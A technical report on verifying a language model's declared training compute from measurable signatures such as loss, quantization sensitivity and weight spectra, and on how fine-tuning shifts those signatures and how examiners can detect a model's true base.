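Larger disturbances could in principle add information, but the two groups disagree about their effects. Springer and colleagues compared the quadratic prediction with the actual loss for models trained on 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens. The actual loss was much higher than predicted for large noise and for a fine-tune on news articles. Watts and colleagues found that the prediction was usually too high for models fine-tuned on code, and that it became less accurate as pretraining got longer. The models and tasks differed, so both findings may be right. An examiner should measure the damage at several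 noise sizes rather than use small noise to predict the damage from large noise.

Noise has some practical advantages over rounding. An examiner can average over many random draws and calculate how uncertain the result is. The examiner doesn't have to choose a rounding method, but does have to choose how to scale the noise. Noise also works when a developer releases only a 4-bit model, for which the examiner can't calculate quantization loss. The examiner can convert the rounded weights back to 16 bits and add noise to them. Under the quadratic formula, this raises the loss by the same average amount as adding noise to the original weights.

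Comparing the damage from rounding with the damage from random noise might also help to identify quantization-aware training. In a model that has never trained with rounding, noise as large as the 4-bit rounding error (about 0.12 standard deviations) should do roughly as much damage as the rounding, if the quadratic formula holds for changes that large. A model that withstands rounding much better than noise has probably trained with rounding. This comparison is untested on language models, and it would probably not detect SAM, which reduced the damage from both rounding and noise.

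## Loss on ordinary text, token by token, as a fingerprint of training length

Rounding, noise and further training all show how much a model degrades when its weights are disturbed. An examiner can also measure the model's loss on ordinary text without changing the weights. In principle, an examiner who knows the parameter count N could then solve Hoffmann and colleagues' loss law for D, the number of training tokens.

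### Solving the loss law for tokens

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the law, gives more precise constants than the published ones, taken from comments that Hoffmann's group left in the source files of their paper:

L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

For Llama-3-8B, the floor E, the parameter term and the data term are 1.693, 0.178 and 0.072. The data term is less than 4 percent of the total and shrinks slowly as the training data grows. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula to models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The table uses both sets of constants to predict how far the loss falls in two comparisons that could decide whether a model breaks a legal limit.

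| Comparison | Fall in loss, Hoffmann constants | Fall in loss, FineWeb-Edu constants |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, from 15 to 21 trillion tokens | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| 405 billion parameters, from 4 to 15.6 trillion tokens | 0.034 | 0.007 |

To use a difference of 0.007, the examiner would have to know every other influence on the loss to the same precision. With the Hoffmann constants, a loss 0.04 too low makes the estimate of D for Llama-3-8B 17 times too high. If the loss is 0.08 too low, the data term becomes negative and the formula has no solution.

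The columns differ about fivefold, mainly because β is 0.28 in one fit and 0.45 in the other. *Chinchilla Scaling* reports a similar problem. Its refit of the law to 240 data points gave values of E and β that differed significantly from the originals, while A, B and α did not. Errors in E and β matter most because the examiner subtracts E from the measured loss and then raises the result to the power 1/β.

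The law is hard to fit. The standard procedure searches for the best five constants from 4,500 starting points, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses how quite different sets of constants can fit the same data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in a popular shortcut that estimates only the two exponents. Most importantly for overtrained models, *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) argues that a fitted law extrapolates reliably only if the models used to fit it cover a wide range of D/N. In its fits on Wikipedia text, A was 4.26 million with one choice of training runs and 239 with another. To judge a model like Llama-3-8B, the examiner would want reference models with thousands of tokens per parameter.

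### What the model read matters more than how much

Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on each of six datasets. The fitted floor E was 2.15 for general web text, 2.00 for FineWeb-Edu, 1.33 for mathematical text and 0.86 for computer code. Code is more repetitive than prose, so a perfect predictor would also have a lower loss on it. Even the two web-text floors differ by 0.15, which is twice Llama-3-8B's whole data term.

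Each of those models was tested on the kind of text it had trained on. An examiner would remove part of this problem by giving every model the same text, but a model would still predict that text better if it had trained on similar text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also estimated the floor for one fixed test, the loss on correct answers in HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday scenes continue. The floor was 2.08 to 2.12 after training on any of four general datasets, 2.39 after mathematical text and 2.48 after code. Even the spread of 0.04 among the general datasets is larger than the fall in loss that would reveal a declaration that was wrong by a factor of four for the 405-billion-parameter model.

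*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) plots each checkpoint's loss on one text against its loss on another, for over 6,000 checkpoints. Checkpoints from one training recipe fall on a smooth curve, with longer-trained models further along it. Changing the training data moved the whole curve, and even removing duplicate passages shifted it slightly. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture had only a small effect, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost none.

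An examiner can choose reference models by comparing losses on several texts. If the unknown model's losses lie on the same curves as a reference model's, the two were probably trained on similar data. If they lie on different curves, the average loss isn't a reliable measure of D. To compare models with different tokenizers, Mayilvahanan and colleagues converted the loss to bits per byte of text. For example, a loss of 2.0 per token is 0.73 bits per character of English with Llama 3's tokenizer, and 0.91 with Llama 2's, which has shorter tokens.

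If the developer declares the data mixture, calibration becomes cheaper. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the losses of two models with the same N and D, trained on different datasets, follow a simple curve:

L₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

Once a law had been fitted for one dataset, training as few as eight models on a new dataset was enough to predict the new dataset's law well. The predictions held at 20 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, but Llama-3-8B used about 15,000 times as much compute as that model.

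Benchmark scores would tell an examiner who already has the loss almost nothing more about D. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports on 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Models with the same pretraining loss performed the same on 12 tasks, regardless of their size or token count.

### When a model learns each token

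Average loss combines tokens that need very different amounts of training to predict. The "of" in "a lot of" is easy to predict after very little training, while the surname of a minor historical figure may take trillions of training tokens, and some tokens are never predictable. If models learn tokens in a fixed order, the last ones a model has learned might show how long it was trained.

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained the same 124-million-parameter model five times, with different random starting weights and a different order of the same text. Each run processed 33 billion tokens, or about 270 per parameter. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and measured each one's loss on a million tokens of unseen text.

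After 100 training steps, 99.8 percent of what the models wrote was "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, their predictions closely matched plain word frequencies. The predictions then came to resemble those based on the previous one, two, three and four tokens, in that order. The models learned frequent tokens earlier and were less likely to forget them later.

Chang and colleagues found that tokens were learned at similar points across five training runs. They defined a token's age of acquisition as the point, on a logarithmic scale of training steps, where its loss has fallen halfway from chance to its minimum. These ages had a correlation of 0.84 between runs. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93 percent of other tokens' curves. But the five runs shared one recipe and one dataset, so this is a best case for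 an examiner.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, scaled this up to over 110 runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters and 1 to 300 billion training tokens. They found that the loss on a single token usually stays flat, drops over a fairly short stretch of training and then stays flat again. They described each drop with a curve:

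ℓ(a) ≈ ℓ_post + Δ × [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−λ(a − τ)))]

Here a is the amount of training, τ is the token's learning time, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness and ℓ_post is the loss afterwards. The drops looked similar across kinds of text, with a median Δ of about 0.8, but τ varied. Models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, and the sum of all the drops reproduced the smooth fall of the average loss.

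| Property of the token | Learned earlier | Learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Books, papers, general web pages | Reasoning, question answering, code |
| Frequency in the training data | Common | Rare |
| Preceding text needed to predict it | A few tokens | Hundreds of tokens |

Mathematics and factual knowledge fell between the two groups of sources. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) found a similar order with a different method. The paper estimated how far each training example moved the weights towards their final values in 18 versions of Pythia. Literary text had the most influence early in training, and scientific and technical text became more important later.

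### Dating a model by what it has learned

None of these experiments estimates D for a finished model. Wang and colleagues need many checkpoints from a run to find τ, and an examiner usually has only the last one. The examiner could measure τ on the checkpoints of a reference model, sort the tokens of a test text into groups by τ, and find the group where the unknown model starts to predict badly.

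The loss law gives a rough idea of how precise this method could be. If Llama-3-8B had trained on 21 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion, the Hoffmann constants predict that its average loss would be 0.007 lower. If the loss on each learned token drops by about 0.8, fewer than 1 percent of tokens would account for the whole change, or about 8,000 tokens in a test of a million. The loss on a token also changes for other reasons. *Rho-1* (2024) followed about 320,000 tokens through a pretraining run. The loss fell noticeably for 26 percent of them, was already low for 51 percent, and rose for 12 percent.

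Single tokens are therefore too noisy to use, and an examiner would have to average over large groups of them. The order of learning also becomes less certain late in training. Wang and colleagues trained two models on a synthetic arithmetic task, each with a different mixture of easy and hard problems. Among the 5,955 test problems that both learned during the observed period, the order of learning correlated at 0.87 between the two models. The scatter was widest among the problems learned last, which are the ones an examiner would need for a long-trained model.

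The data mixture also affects how fast a model learns. When Wang and colleagues shifted 10 percentage points of the training mixture towards problems the model was just about to learn, it reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner. With real text, a similar change made the loss fall 11 percent faster. Developers choose their data carefully, so a model may have learned more than expected from its token count. An error of 11 percent in D would be tolerable, but commercial developers can tune their mixtures much further than one experiment did.

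The evidence also comes from models trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than the models that matter most for this signature. The longest run for which Wang and colleagues measured learning times from checkpoints used 200 tokens per parameter, about a tenth as many as Llama-3-8B.

### Repeated passages and the gap between seen and unseen text

A model can also predict a passage well because it saw that passage in training. This kind of memorization might grow steadily with the amount of training text. Researchers usually study it in the Pythia models because those models' training data is public.

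*Pythia* (2023) reports that the sequences its 12-billion-parameter model memorized were spread evenly through the training order. This would suggest that the number of memorized sequences rises in proportion to D, but *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) measured the same model at intermediate checkpoints and found slower growth. It also found that highly duplicated passages made up a smaller share of the memorized text as training went on.

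Other results suggest that much of this memorization happens early. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) compared passages that Pythia had memorized by the end of training with control passages. The model's losses on the two groups had separated by step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training. By step 10,000, 7 percent of the way through, it could reproduce more than 80 percent of the memorized passages.

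If memorized passages are spread evenly through the data, the model can't yet have trained on most of them at that point. It had probably trained on copies or close variants of them, or could predict them easily anyway. The number of passages a model can recite is therefore a weak measure of how long the rest of training lasted.

The particular passages a model has memorized keep changing during training. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) tested ways to predict which sequences the finished 12-billion-parameter model would memorize. A checkpoint of the same model after about 16 percent of training had memorized fewer of those sequences than the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model had.

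The gap in loss between seen and unseen text may be more useful. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) studies a developer who hands over training data and checkpoints for someone else to check. In a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, the memorization effect faded late in training until the distributions for seen and unseen data nearly overlapped. In a model with a billion parameters, the effect was still clear in the last few checkpoints. Both models saw 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 per parameter for the smaller and 300 for the larger. A small gap might therefore indicate many tokens per parameter, but this comparison can't establish that because the models also differ in size.

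An examiner also has to know which text the model saw, and some researchers try to work this out from the model's outputs. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) describes the task as deciding whether a passage was in the training data from the loss and the entropy (how uncertain the model was before it saw the token) at each token. But an examiner who used such a detector to find seen text, and then measured the gap on that text, would be reasoning in a circle, since the detector picks out passages with unusual losses.

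### What post-training does to the loss

The discussion so far concerns base models. Instruction tuning changes the loss on plain text far more than it changes most other signatures. In Altaf's test, post-training raised Qwen3-0.6B's loss on Wikipedia text by 1.02. If the model saw 36 trillion tokens, its data term is 0.056 under the Hoffmann constants, so post-training raised the loss by 18 times the most that further pretraining could have lowered it. An examiner who treated the new loss as a base model's would estimate D at about a billion tokens.

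The estimate of two tokens per parameter is not credible, because a model trained that little could not do school arithmetic as well as this one does. Its loss no longer matches its abilities as it does in base models, where 28 models with equal loss also performed equally well.

The rise also seems too large to come only from the model forgetting what it learned last. A token's loss typically falls by about 0.8 when a model learns it, and only a small share of tokens are learned late in training, so forgetting all of them would raise the average loss by a few hundredths. A rise of 1.02 requires either an increase on most tokens or very large increases on some of them. Altaf reports only the average, which is consistent with both.

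This result comes from one small model and one kind of text, and other developers' post-training may change the loss less. The loss after fine-tuning also depends on how fragile the base model was, as Springer and colleagues showed with small models.

### Changes of style and changes of knowledge

A model fine-tuned as an assistant is trained to answer questions. On an encyclopedia article, it may give too much probability to greetings, headings or a polite summary, even though it has kept its knowledge of the facts in the article. Lin and colleagues (2024), whose work Altaf cites, found that base and aligned models differ mainly on stylistic tokens. Their comparison used text the models write, so it supports this explanation for plain text but doesn't prove it.

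A light fine-tune can easily change a model's style but can't do much about its general knowledge. A fact that appears once in every 100 billion tokens of web text would have appeared about 150 times in Llama-3-8B's pretraining data, while a billion tokens of the same kind of text have about a 1 percent chance of containing it. Light fine-tuning on general text therefore can't supply what a longer pretraining run would have taught, even if it improves the model's loss. A fine-tune on chosen text can teach chosen facts, so an examiner who tests rare knowledge should keep the questions private.

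It is easier to damage a model's knowledge than to add to it. In the synthetic experiment, Wang and colleagues resumed training for 10,000 steps, or 2.5 percent of the original run, with 5 percent of the examples replaced by problems the model had learned early, now paired with wrong answers. The model forgot some of what it had mastered, and its loss rose. The loss then went on falling at about its old rate, so the damage remained as a lasting offset.

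An examiner could try to remove the effect of style. The simplest way is to give the model long passages and count the loss only on the later tokens, after the earlier text has made it obvious that this is an article and not a conversation. Another is to train the received model and the reference models briefly on ordinary web text, then compare their losses. Chang and colleagues' models learned plain word frequencies within their first 33 million tokens, which suggests that a model would relearn a general writing style quickly. But their models started from random weights, and none of these studies measures how many tokens an assistant needs to recover its base model's loss, or whether it recovers fully.

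An examiner can check whether such a correction has worked by sorting the test tokens by when a reference model learned them. A model with too little pretraining should do worse mainly on the tokens that models learn late, such as rare names, code and words that depend on distant context. A change of style should also raise the loss on tokens that every model learns in its first few thousand steps. If the loss on these early tokens is still unusually high after the correction, some of the fine-tuning's effect remains, and the loss on the late tokens will make the training look shorter than it was.

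## What moving the signatures costs

Fine-tuning that shifts a signature may also make the model worse. Examiners can plot the shift, expressed as the factor by which it changes the estimate of D, against the compute the fine-tune used and the capability the model lost. A signature is weak evidence of training compute if it shifts a lot with little compute and little lost capability, and strong evidence if it shifts only when the model breaks.

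Fine-tuning takes little compute compared with pretraining, about 1/15,000 as much for a billion-token fine-tune of Llama-3-8B. Lost capability has to be measured in a different unit.

### Converting a rise in loss into tokens

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's loss on ordinary text by ΔL. By the loss law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model of the same size with less pretraining would have the same loss. Call its token count D_eff. N has not changed, so the terms E and A/N^α cancel, which leaves

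B/D_eff^β = B/D^β + ΔL

D_eff = (D^−β + ΔL/B)^(−1/β)

In this sense the fine-tune has undone D − D_eff tokens of pretraining. For Llama-3-8B, D is 15 trillion tokens, and the data term B/D^β is 0.072 with the more precise Hoffmann constants. Raising that term by 0.01, or 14 percent, gives a D_eff of 9.5 trillion. The fine-tune has undone 37 percent of the pretraining tokens, or about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 5,500 times the compute of the billion-token fine-tune.

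The answer depends heavily on the constants:

| Constants | Data term at 15 trillion tokens | Undone by +0.01, at 100 billion tokens | Undone by +0.01, at 15 trillion | Undone by +0.05, at 15 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, rounded as published | 0.084 | 10% | 33% | 81% |
| Hoffmann, more precise | 0.072 | 11% | 37% | 84% |
| Fit to C4 web text | 0.034 | 13% | 52% | 92% |
| *Chinchilla Scaling* refit | 0.032 | 13% | 53% | 93% |
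| 2026 refit | 0.031 | 13% | 53% | 93% |

The C4 constants come from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which forces α and β to be equal, and the last row comes from *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). All five sets nearly agree at 100 billion tokens, because the Hoffmann runs covered 5 to 500 billion. Llama-3-8B was trained on 30 times as many tokens as the longest of those runs. It was also trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, while the Hoffmann runs reached at most 341, according to *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*. The FineWeb-Edu constants, which come from a different dataset, give a data term of about 0.008, so a 0.01 rise in loss is equivalent to removing about four fifths of the training tokens.

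Better fitting might not remove the disagreement. *Ambiguous Fits* took four published sets of training runs, including Meta's for Llama 3, and searched for every set of constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When these fits were extrapolated to 300 times the largest run's compute, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, but that doesn't settle how large the data term is at 15 trillion tokens.

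Even with perfect constants, the conversion assumes that a model with a higher loss has retained less of what it learned in pretraining. Shen and colleagues give some support for this. In their chess models, pretraining loss predicted how well a model solved puzzles after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, and a one-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern in mathematics. But they measured the loss before post-training. Post-training can raise the loss by changing the model's style, and the conversion then overstates how much the model has forgotten.

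### How much fine-tuning forgets

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured forgetting directly as a rise in loss on pretraining text. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, each on about 100 tokens per parameter. They then trained all the weights on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from one of 12 domains, such as code, legal text or emails, and stopped where the loss on unseen text from that domain was lowest. Their law for the rise is

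ΔL = A × D_ft^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

where D_ft is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens and p is the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The constants here are fitted separately for each domain and have nothing to do with Hoffmann's. For computer code, α is 0.61, β is 0.33 and E is 0.05. A hundred times more fine-tuning text therefore makes the first term 4.6 times larger, and a model 31 times bigger makes it 8 times smaller. The law gives these rises in loss after fine-tuning on 30 million tokens of code:

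| Model | No pretraining text mixed in | 1% pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million parameters | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 1.27 billion parameters | 0.12 | 0.06 |

In the larger model, a rise of 0.12 undoes the training from about 70 percent of its 100 billion pretraining tokens, and a rise of 0.06 undoes about half. Bethune and colleagues estimate that their smaller models lost up to 80 percent of their pretraining progress.

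The floor E, between 0.05 and 0.06 in all the domains, does not shrink with model size. At 8 billion parameters, six times the largest model in the study, the law gives a rise of 0.07, most of which is the floor. For a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, this would count as undoing more than 90 percent of pretraining, which is hard to believe. Bethune and colleagues explain the floor by the learning rate. They fine-tuned at a constant rate, higher than the rate at the end of pretraining, which cancels part of the benefit of the final decay even when the new text is ordinary pretraining text. If so, the floor mostly reflects the loss of that benefit rather than a loss of knowledge, and lowering the rate again might recover some of it, though they did not test that.

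The best evidence on how the number of tuned parameters affects forgetting comes from LoRA. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on instructions or recent news articles, at ranks from 8 to 256. Each run lasted 260 steps and covered about 4 million tokens. Forgetting grew with both the number of steps and the rank, but nearly all of the variation followed the fine-tuning loss. For each 0.1 that the loss on the new data fell, forgetting rose by 0.17 for instructions and 0.11 for news, whatever the rank. Stopping early or tuning fewer parameters reduced forgetting only by making the model learn less.

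These figures can't be used in the token conversion. Kalajdzievski's measure is the cross-entropy between the fine-tuned model's predictions and the base model's, so it counts every change in the predictions, including improvements.

The result suggests that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, as Biderman, Portes and colleagues found, because it also learns less. That may not be the whole explanation, since the straight-line relation tended to underestimate forgetting when Kalajdzievski checked other methods and very different numbers of tuned parameters. A matched test would stop LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same loss on the new task and then compare the forgetting.

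Researchers disagree about whether bigger models forget more. Kalajdzievski cites work by Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more, and accuracy on social science questions fell from 36 to 26 percent after training on a series of tasks. Bethune and colleagues found that larger models forgot less. Both may be right, because Luo and colleagues scored benchmarks while Bethune and colleagues measured text loss. Few of these studies, even among those from 2025 and 2026, tested models with more than 7 billion parameters.

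### Which costs a developer can avoid

Mixing in pretraining text is the least demanding remedy. At p = 1 percent, one of the runs by Bethune and colleagues needed only about 600,000 pretraining tokens to reach its best checkpoint. The added text barely affected the loss on the new domain, and sometimes improved it by reducing overfitting, but training took more steps to reach the same point. When the team reused a small stock of pretraining text many times during a long fine-tune, the model overfitted to that text too, and forgetting increased.

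Another remedy is to keep the weights close to the base model. Springer and colleagues analysed this in their linear network by adding a penalty to the fine-tuning objective:

‖θ − A_ft‖² + λ‖θ − θ_base‖²

A_ft is the matrix that would solve the new task perfectly, θ is the network's current matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a feature the network has already learned, with strength b in the base model and f in the new task, the minimum is at

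s = (f + λb)/(1 + λ)

The penalty shrinks the distance moved by a factor of 1 + λ. If the base model had learned the feature perfectly, the forgetting on that feature is (s − b)², so it shrinks by a factor of (1 + λ)². The error left on the new task is (λ/(1 + λ))² × (f − b)². At λ = 1, the weights move half as far and forgetting falls to a quarter, but a quarter of the original error on the new task remains. Within this model, no value of λ lets a developer move the weights far and also avoid forgetting.

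Lowering the learning rate has a similar effect in real models. Springer and colleagues found that lower rates did less damage to their small models' predictions of web text but often left the models worse at the new task. They did not test an explicit penalty on language models.

Pretraining text may prevent forgetting without the same sacrifice, because it penalizes damage to ordinary predictions rather than movement of the weights. The weights could still move far in directions that leave those predictions intact. The unchanged loss on the new task is consistent with this, but Bethune and colleagues did not measure how far the weights moved. That distance matters because the bounds on the spectrum depend on the size of the update, while the text-loss signature depends on the damage.

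When fine-tuning shifts text loss, the shift is itself the damage to the model's performance, so a fine-tune that avoids forgetting also barely changes the loss the examiner measures. The other signatures aren't tied to performance in this way. A fine-tune could in principle shift quantization loss without changing the unrounded model's predictions much.

### Benchmarks and text loss can disagree

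A developer who sells an assistant cares more about its answers than about its loss on encyclopedia articles. Changing the weights can harm either one more than the other. Post-training made Qwen3-0.6B better at arithmetic, though by the token conversion it undid nearly all of the model's pretraining.

A model's benchmark score can also stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 6,400 instruction examples, about two millionths as many tokens as it was pretrained on. Its score on hard science questions fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 percent, but it gave a different answer to 32.8 percent of them. Some of those changes must have been from one wrong answer to another, so 32.8 percent overstates the lost knowledge, though the two-point drop understates it. The fine-tuned models also refused fewer harmful requests. Out of 50, the original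 refused 32, the version fine-tuned on news refused 24, and the version fine-tuned on instructions refused 16.

How a benchmark counts success also matters. Shen and colleagues scored their chess models on whether one attempt solved a puzzle and on whether any of 16 attempts did. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the single-attempt score. In larger models, though, it left the 16-attempt score nearly flat, and more pretraining often raised that score more. An examiner looking for a shortfall in pretraining would therefore learn more from the 16-attempt score, if the pattern holds outside chess.

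### Which signatures move most cheaply

The table compares the signatures using the largest relevant shifts from this and earlier sections. Each row comes from a different model and a different kind of training, so the order is rough.

| Signature | What moved it | Effect on the estimate of D | Cost to the model | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss on plain text | Instruction tuning of Qwen3-0.6B | About 36,000 times too low | None on arithmetic, which improved | Loss and score measured; estimate inferred from the loss law |
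| Largest singular values | LoRA at rank 256 on Mistral-7B | Unknown | Common-sense score down 9 points | New singular directions measured; effect on D never calibrated |
| Quantization loss | QAT on Llama-2-7B, tested at 6 bits | Almost 9 times too low | Slight, judged by the rounded model | Loss measured; estimate inferred from the published law |
| Sensitivity to disturbance | Sharpness-aware training for the last 50 billion tokens | Unknown | 0.3 points of accuracy before rounding | Measured for rounding, against an ordinary finish; inferred for noise |
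| Bulk of the weight spectrum | Instruction tuning | At most 1.4 times | None apparent | Shift measured; slope inferred from two models |

Text loss seems the easiest signature to raise, and ordinary developers raise it without trying. The bulk of the spectrum seems the hardest to move, since even random updates that ruined Qwen3-0.6B barely shifted it.

Compute is harder to compare because the QAT and sharpness-aware phases were both too long to count as light fine-tuning, and no one has shown how much of either effect would remain with a hundredth of the compute.

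Judged by text loss, a light fine-tune can easily make a model look less trained but can hardly make it look more trained. With the more precise Hoffmann constants, Llama-3-8B would need about 10 trillion more tokens of pretraining to lower its loss by 0.01, while a few million tokens of fine-tuning could raise it by the same amount.

Altaf's work on Qwen3-0.6B comes closest to a joint measurement, recording effective rank, text loss and arithmetic for the same updates. It did not include quantization loss or sensitivity to noise at several sizes, the signatures for which the cost of a light fine-tune is least certain.

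## Detecting that a model has been fine-tuned

A few million tokens of fine-tuning can shift some signatures a long way, so an examiner needs to know whether a model has had any. This is often easy to tell, because a model that answers questions like an assistant and predicts encyclopedia articles badly has almost certainly been through post-training, and its developer usually says so. It is harder to tell whether a model presented as a base model has had extra training, or whether an assistant has had more than its developer declared. How much an examiner can find out depends mainly on whether they have an earlier version of the model to compare it with.

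### Comparing a model with its declared base

If the developer hands over both the final model and its base, the examiner should first check that the final model descends from the base. The cosine between their weights is a good test, because two models that began from different random weights end up almost exactly orthogonal. For two unrelated matrices with d entries each, averaging about zero, the cosine has a mean near zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For a million entries that standard deviation is 0.001, so even a cosine of 0.05 would be fifty standard deviations from zero.

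Altaf ran this check on every published pair before measuring the updates, and one pair failed. The supervised checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main version of the released base model, across all 112 matrices compared. The two models did not share their initial random weights. The Allen Institute also publishes checkpoints from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, as side branches of the base model's repository. The final checkpoint of the third mid-training run had a cosine of 0.995 with the supervised model.

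An examiner with only the main file would have correctly concluded that the declared base was the wrong one. That doesn't mean anyone was hiding anything, because uploading a base model from a different run by mistake would give the same result as deliberately handing over a decoy. The model card does not explain the mismatch, and Altaf did not confirm the cause with the Institute. In this case an outsider could find the real parent because the Institute had published it, but with most developers the examiner would have to ask for the real parent.

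A close relative of the parent model is harder to rule out. The first two mid-training runs, which the model card describes as exploratory, had a cosine of 0.991 with the supervised model, compared with 0.995 for the true parent. If the updates are unrelated to the old weights, 0.995 corresponds to a relative update size ρ of about 10 percent and 0.991 to about 13 percent. An examiner who mistook one of the exploratory runs for the parent would identify the right model family but overstate the size of the update by about a third.

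The size and rank of the weight difference can't replace the cosine as a test of whether two models are related. Two unrelated models with weights of equal norm differ by ρ = √2, or 141 percent, which is less than the 156 percent between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and its true base. The cosine separates these cases, since it is near zero for unrelated models and stayed between 0.20 and 0.60 for all three specialist models. The rank measures are worse still. The difference between the supervised OLMo model and the wrong base had a stable rank of 7.7 percent of full rank, against 8.0 percent for the real supervised update and 33.6 percent for noise. Judged by rank alone, the unrelated pair would have looked like a model and its ordinary fine-tune.

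Comparing files value by value can also miss a true parent. The supervised OLMo model shares none of its stored weights exactly with its parent, probably because the Institute stored the parent in a 32-bit format. The cosine comparison also requires both files to list the same weights in the same order, but some conversion tools reorder rows when they change the file format. Reordering doesn't change the singular values, so if two models have a low cosine but nearly identical spectra, the examiner should check for a conversion problem before calling them unrelated.

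### Whether the declared fine-tuning explains the update

Once the examiner has the right parent model, they can compare the update to its weights with what the developer declared. The crudest check is the size of the update. Ordinary instruction tuning moved weights by 1 to 13 percent, so a 90 percent update would need explaining if the developer had declared instruction tuning. Size is much less useful for finer questions because it depends heavily on the learning rate.

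The method of fine-tuning is easier to confirm. A rank-16 LoRA changes each weight matrix it modifies by a matrix of rank 16 at most, apart from tiny singular values due to rounding, while full fine-tuning leaves a difference of nearly full rank. If the developer then trained all the weights, the total difference would have nearly full rank and this check would miss the LoRA. The new singular directions that LoRA tends to create might still be visible, though nobody seems to have tested that.

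To find these intruder dimensions, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* compares the ten strongest singular directions of the fine-tuned matrix with every singular direction of the base matrix. A direction is an intruder if its highest cosine with any base direction is below a chosen threshold. In Llama-2-7B, LoRA left intruders at ranks up to 256. Full fine-tuning left almost none, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, which count fairly similar directions as intruders. Four variants of LoRA also left them, and the number of intruders grew in proportion to the size of the fine-tuning dataset before levelling off. But LoRA at rank 2,048 left none, and neither did the rank-256 adapters for OLMo 2 described earlier, so the absence of intruders doesn't rule out LoRA.

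It is harder to check what data the developer used. Altaf compared the 16 strongest directions of updates from different runs, with the overlap measure used earlier for preference training:

| Runs compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, different seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Different kinds of data | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Random directions | 0.02–0.04 | 0.02–0.04 |

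An examiner could repeat the declared fine-tune from the declared base and check whether the new update points in the same direction as the developer's. The gap between the first two rows is wide for SmolLM2 but narrow for Qwen, where any two fine-tunes overlap several times more than chance. These runs also shared their optimizer settings. With a commercial model, a low overlap might only mean that the examiner used the wrong learning rate.

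The base model's leading directions can help to distinguish training from noise. Turkoglu and colleagues found that fine-tuning disturbs these directions far more than random updates of the same size do. If the directions have turned much further than a random update would turn them, rounding or file conversion is an unlikely cause. They are less reliable for testing whether one model descends from another. One satellite-image model was fine-tuned to classify crops from time series, with an update larger than its original weights. The overlap between its 32 leading directions before and after fine-tuning was 0.12 in the attention matrices and 0.07 in the MLP matrices, compared with about 0.03 for two unrelated sets of 32 directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions.

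None of these comparisons shows which model came first. The cosine is symmetric. A developer could also present an already fine-tuned model as the base, and its cosine with the final model would still be very high.

### Working out who came from whom

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) presents a method that tries to recover which model came first. The paper aims to reconstruct family trees of public models, since over 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face lack information about their heritage. The method groups models by the distance between their weights, links the closest ones within each group, and then decides which model in each linked pair is the parent.

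Distance works because siblings usually lie further from each other than from their parent. If two models each move a distance ρ from the same parent, and c is the cosine between their two updates, then

distance between siblings = ρ × √(2(1 − c))

If two models fine-tuned from the same parent are each a distance ρ from it, and their updates are unrelated, they are 1.41ρ from each other. These siblings are closer to each other than to their parent only when c, the cosine similarity between their updates, is above one half. Horwitz and colleagues tested a hard case, in which three copies of one image model were fine-tuned identically except for the random seed, and the siblings were still further from each other than from their parent. For LoRA models, they used the rank of the weight difference instead of the distance.

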